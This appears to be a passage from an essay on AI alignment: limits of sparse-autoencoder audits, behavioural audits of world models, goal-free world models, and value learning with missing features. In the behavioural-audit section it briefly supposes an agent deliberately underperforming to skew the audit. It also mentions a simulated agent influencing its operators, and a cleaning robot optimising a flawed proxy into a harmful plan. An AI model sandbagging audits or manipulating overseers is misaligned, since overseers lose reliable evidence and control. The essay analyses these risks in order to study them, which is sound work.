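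*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested completeness on artificial data with known features. Each example was a list of 100 numbers made from about 20 of 3,200 features, some common and some rare. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

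When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK, which differs only slightly in design, recovered 3. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on data in which some features occur only alongside others. None recovered every feature, although they rebuilt the data almost perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found the same gap between rebuilding data and recovering features in a larger artificial benchmark.

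Dictionaries for trained networks are incomplete too. In the chess study, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on how well their entries matched known facts about the board, while probes scored 0.98, so the networks contained facts that the dictionaries missed. If a dictionary for a delivery robot has no entry for mud, that is only weak evidence that the robot doesn't represent mud, especially if mud is rare.

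Larger dictionaries help, but perhaps only up to a point. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report a fitted formula for the share of variation that a dictionary of N entries leaves unexplained:

0.186 + 2.708 · N^(−0.317).

This gives 31% for 16,384 entries and 22% for about a million. If the formula holds for larger dictionaries, the share never falls below 18.6%. The leftover activity could include rare features, dense patterns that don't break up into a few directions, or fitting errors.

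A dictionary can also have an entry for a feature and still miss many of its occurrences. Suppose a network has one direction for "a door is unlocked" and another for "the back door is unlocked". When the back door is unlocked, both directions are active. Training penalises an autoencoder for the total activity of its entries, so using a separate entry for each direction incurs a penalty of 2 units. If the back-door entry includes both directions, it can rebuild the same activity alone with a penalty of 1 unit, and the general entry stays off. Anyone who relied on the general entry would miss every unlocked back door. Researchers call this absorption. In a dictionary for a smaller Gemma model, an entry for words beginning with S stayed off for the word "short".

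A large dictionary does not show that the network stores a large posterior. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data with only two true features, where a 1,000-entry dictionary did better on the training objective than the best two-entry dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger dictionaries contain some entries missing from smaller ones, and concluded that the choice of size is subjective.

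Familiar names for the entries are also weak evidence that the features come from the world. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a real language model while keeping parts of them random or close to random. These versions scored 0.87 on an automated test of how well descriptions predict when entries are active, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They did about as well as ordinary autoencoders on a standard editing test, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that even an untrained dictionary matches more human concepts as it grows, because a longer list has more chances of a match.

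Shi and colleagues report that trained directions still did much better than random ones on a harder test, which measured whether changing a few entries could control how a model works out who receives an object in a sentence.

Dictionaries also vary between training runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training the same autoencoder twice can give different concepts. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that the entries that reappear carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activity and predict the next word, so this variation may matter less than it seems. But an entry with little effect on average could be the one a particular person needs.

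Choosing the text to train an autoencoder on is also a choice about what matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on clinical text left less of its recoverable structure unexplained than general-purpose ones did. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that the best possible dictionary must satisfy. Real dictionaries met these conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed as the data became less similar. A researcher who wants to know whether a robot can serve asthmatic people should therefore include many situations with fumes in the autoencoder's training data.

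### Auditing a world model through behaviour

The extraction procedure of Richens and colleagues offers another kind of audit, using only an agent's choices. Its strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of a probe's. Choices that depend on a transition probability show that the agent uses it, but not how the agent stores it. The procedure also can't detect facts that the agent stores but never uses.

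The auditor still has to decide what to ask about, because the recovered model won't include mud if none of the goals involve it. A house has too many possible states for an auditor to test more than a small selection of transitions. The method also assumes that the agent pursues the auditor's goals competently, so the estimates could be wrong if it performed badly on purpose. Rare and irreversible events need a separate check because the procedure can miss them.

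### A world model without goals

Both kinds of audit start with a finished agent. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, instead proposes building an interpretable world model with no agent attached. An earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, argued that fully understanding an AI's world model could be enough to align it, and that doing so is more realistic than also understanding its goals and habits of thought.

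Ruthenis notes that people can understand very complicated things despite their small working memory by working in steps, for example by understanding cells, then organs, then bodies. He takes this as evidence that the world itself has layers, each simple given the ones before it, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests. The shortest lossless description of the world would record each shared fact once, at the right layer, so a powerful enough compression program should find the layers.

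Ruthenis would make the result readable by measuring description length in a language people already understand, such as Python. The program might invent better concepts, but it would have to define them in that language, and the shortest definitions should proceed in small steps. Ruthenis compares reading the result to understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

Much of this is still unsolved. The program must learn abstractions from data, recognise them when they appear in a new form, and sort raw data into sets it can learn them from. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about the last step. One commenter thought success would require a major revolution in program induction (the search for programs that explain data) and doubted that research on natural abstractions had yet produced practical methods.

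Another commenter questioned whether a world model can be value-agnostic. There is no limit to what someone could learn about wrinkled shirts, including whether the wrinkles in a wool shirt depend on the sheep's diet, and the commenter argued that only an agent that wants something can decide what is worth studying. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the training data, and that a model can store basic concepts and combine them when needed, as a person can imagine a triangular light bulb without having stored the idea.

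The reply is reasonable, but people still choose the data, so their values influence what the model covers. Lossless compression of that data requires no decision about what to forget, because it keeps every detail, including those that nobody may ever need, such as the order of the books on the shelf.

A third objection is that the world contains agents, and a good enough simulation of one might try to influence the people running it. Ruthenis suggests leaving agents out of the data, since a model of biology or physics could be enough for the uses he has in mind. This wouldn't work for a household assistant, which has to predict what the people in the household will do.

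### Learning weights when the features are adequate

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or instructions. If a person's reward is a weighted sum of d features that the agent already has, the agent only has to estimate the d weights. The models of personal chatbot preferences do this.

Learning ten weights is a far smaller problem than learning a separate value for every outcome. Ten weights, each with a hundred possible levels, contain about 66 bits of information. Since a yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit, a learner needs at least 67 choices, and more if the person is inconsistent. A learner would need at least 19 million choices to learn a complete ranking of the million or so possible states of a house described by twenty yes-or-no facts.

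Good features also let an agent apply what it learns in one situation to another. If it learns from someone's choices about vacuuming how much they dislike noise, it can give noise the same weight when planning to drill a hole. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx argues that this kind of generalisation is unavoidable, because people care about much more than they can show through their actions.

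### A missing feature that moves with another

Now suppose a homeowner's utility for a cleaning plan is

2 × cleanliness − 2 × fumes,

with both measured relative to the average past plan. The robot has a feature for cleanliness but none for fumes. In the past, cleaner floors took more cleaning fluid, so the fumes score has always been about half the cleanliness score. Substituting this into the formula leaves a utility roughly equal to cleanliness, so the robot learns a weight of 1.

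The robot's formula fits the past well. Suppose both scores follow bell curves, cleanliness has a standard deviation of 1, and the fume score deviates from half the cleanliness score with a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula then explains 96% of the variation in the homeowner's utility and correctly predicts about 94% of choices between two random past plans. Since people are sometimes inconsistent, the robot can easily treat the other 6% as mistakes. More choices between plans like these would only make it more certain that the weight is 1.

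Next, the robot searches for better plans and finds a powerful solvent.

| Plan | Cleanliness | Fumes | Robot's score | Homeowner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very thorough past plan | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| New solvent | 6 | 8 | 6 | −4 |

The robot picks the solvent, which the homeowner likes least of all the plans in the table. The learned weight was safe for choosing among familiar plans because it already allowed for fumes at the usual rate. It failed when the robot found a plan that broke the connection between fumes and cleanliness.

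Adding fumes to the features would solve the problem without new choices from the homeowner. The 6% that looked like mistakes were cases where fumes were unusually high or low for the level of cleanliness, so they show how much the homeowner dislikes fumes.

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank worlds low when the pictures show mass graves, but such pictures mostly come from news reports. The AI may learn that people object to reports of mass killing, and then favour worlds where the killing goes unreported. The missing feature is the killing, and the feature that usually accompanies it is the news coverage.

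A follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), argues that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimise. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people or machines aim for it. The cleaning example suggests that the danger depends on how far the search goes beyond familiar options, because an approximation that works well among those can fail badly among new ones.

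### The pointers problem

Both the robot and the homeowner could at least track fumes, but Wentworth is mainly concerned that some things people value may have no counterpart in an AI's world model.

People usually value things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latents they infer from what they see, rather than the sensory input itself or the positions of atoms. They also want these things to go well in reality, not only in their own estimation. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy, even if they will never find out whether the friend is.

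But these latents belong to the person's model of the world, which may be wrong. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Ghosts don't exist, so an AI's accurate world model would contain nothing for that preference to refer to.

Ordinary requests can raise the same problem. Suppose a homeowner asks a robot to get rid of "the damp", which they imagine as a single thing that rises through the walls and causes cold, stains and a musty smell. The robot's model contains a leaking pipe, condensation and mould. The robot may treat the wrong wall if it plans with the homeowner's model. Its own model has no variable for "the damp", so to plan with that model it must work out which of the three the homeowner would want gone.

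Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't avoid the problem, because they would need to predict what the actions would do. An action may not fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern person's. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because their choices can't reveal how much they care about strangers whom those choices will never affect.

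Natural latents offer a partial solution. Wentworth notes that even an alien could recognise the pattern we call "tree", because examining one tree helps to predict others. If a person's concept is a natural latent and an AI makes the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world, then by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem the AI's latents determine the person's concept.

If the AI also stored such concepts separately, identifying one could be easy, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one concept out of 1,000. Without stored concepts to choose from, specifying an arbitrary yes-or-no concept defined over twenty facts about a house could take more than a million answers, one for each combination of facts.

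The solution is only partial because the theorem requires the person and the AI to make the same predictions, while people want an AI's help largely because it can predict things they can't. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the person's concept among the AI's latents, and it doesn't apply to concepts that aren't natural latents. Wentworth accepts that some pointers, like the one to ghosts, probably point to nothing.

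### Learning features before rewards

If the main danger is a missing feature, it may help to let people teach features directly. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a person teaches a robot arm a feature by moving the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "close to the laptop", for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it steadily away. The robot learns a function whose value decreases along the path, then learns from demonstrations or corrections how much weight to give each feature.

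A single movement contains many comparisons. If the robot records 50 positions, it gets 1,225 pairs in which the feature should be stronger in the earlier position. A choice between two complete plans gives only one comparison, and it doesn't show which feature made the difference. In tests with a real robot arm and with people using a simulated one, learning the features first took less data than learning the whole reward at once with a deep network, and the resulting rewards worked better in new situations.

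But the person has to know which feature to teach. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead asks people which behaviours seem similar. Two ways of carrying a cup may look different on camera but seem alike to someone who only cares whether the coffee spills. In simulations and a user study, representations learned from these answers were far from perfect, but they generalised better than those learned without human input or directly from a task.

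Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether judging similarity as people do helps an AI learn human values. Their agents repeatedly chose among actions described in words and received rewards based on people's judgements of those actions. Across ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness, agents generalised better and explored more safely when their similarity judgements were closer to people's.

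For example, suppose 100 actions fall into ten groups of ten, people value all the actions in a group equally, and one group is harmful. An agent that recognises the groups can learn every value by trying one action from each, only one of which is harmful, while an agent that sees no connection between the actions has to try all 100, including the ten harmful ones.

Similarity judgements can also miss differences that matter to some people. Most people might call two cleaning fluids alike if they clean equally well, even if only one gives off strong fumes. Features learned from these judgements would represent the two fluids identically, and no amount of later data from the asthmatic homeowner could separate them.

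### Fixing the features or learning them with the values

The main reason to fix the features first is that each person supplies very little data. A robot can learn features from many people and then learn a newcomer's weights from a few choices. Researchers can also inspect the features before the robot relies on them. If the robot has to learn everything from the homeowner's choices, it can gain little accuracy by discovering fumes, because a formula that omits them already predicts 94% of those choices.

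No one can be sure that a fixed list of features includes everything the next person cares about. Barreto and colleagues could personalise their model when they learned its features alongside personal weights, but not when they learned the features from pooled choices. In Meng and colleagues' reuse experiments, the best features depended on the tasks that came next.

A robot could combine the two by starting with shared features and adding more when those features don't explain a person's choices. This works well when a missing feature causes large, frequent surprises. In the cleaning example, surprises are rare until the robot finds the solvent, so it would have to ask before using any plan far outside its experience. Asking helps only if the homeowner learns about the fumes. If the robot describes the solvent only as "twice as clean," the homeowner will let it use the solvent. The robot's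 world model must therefore predict the fumes before the robot knows whether anyone minds them.
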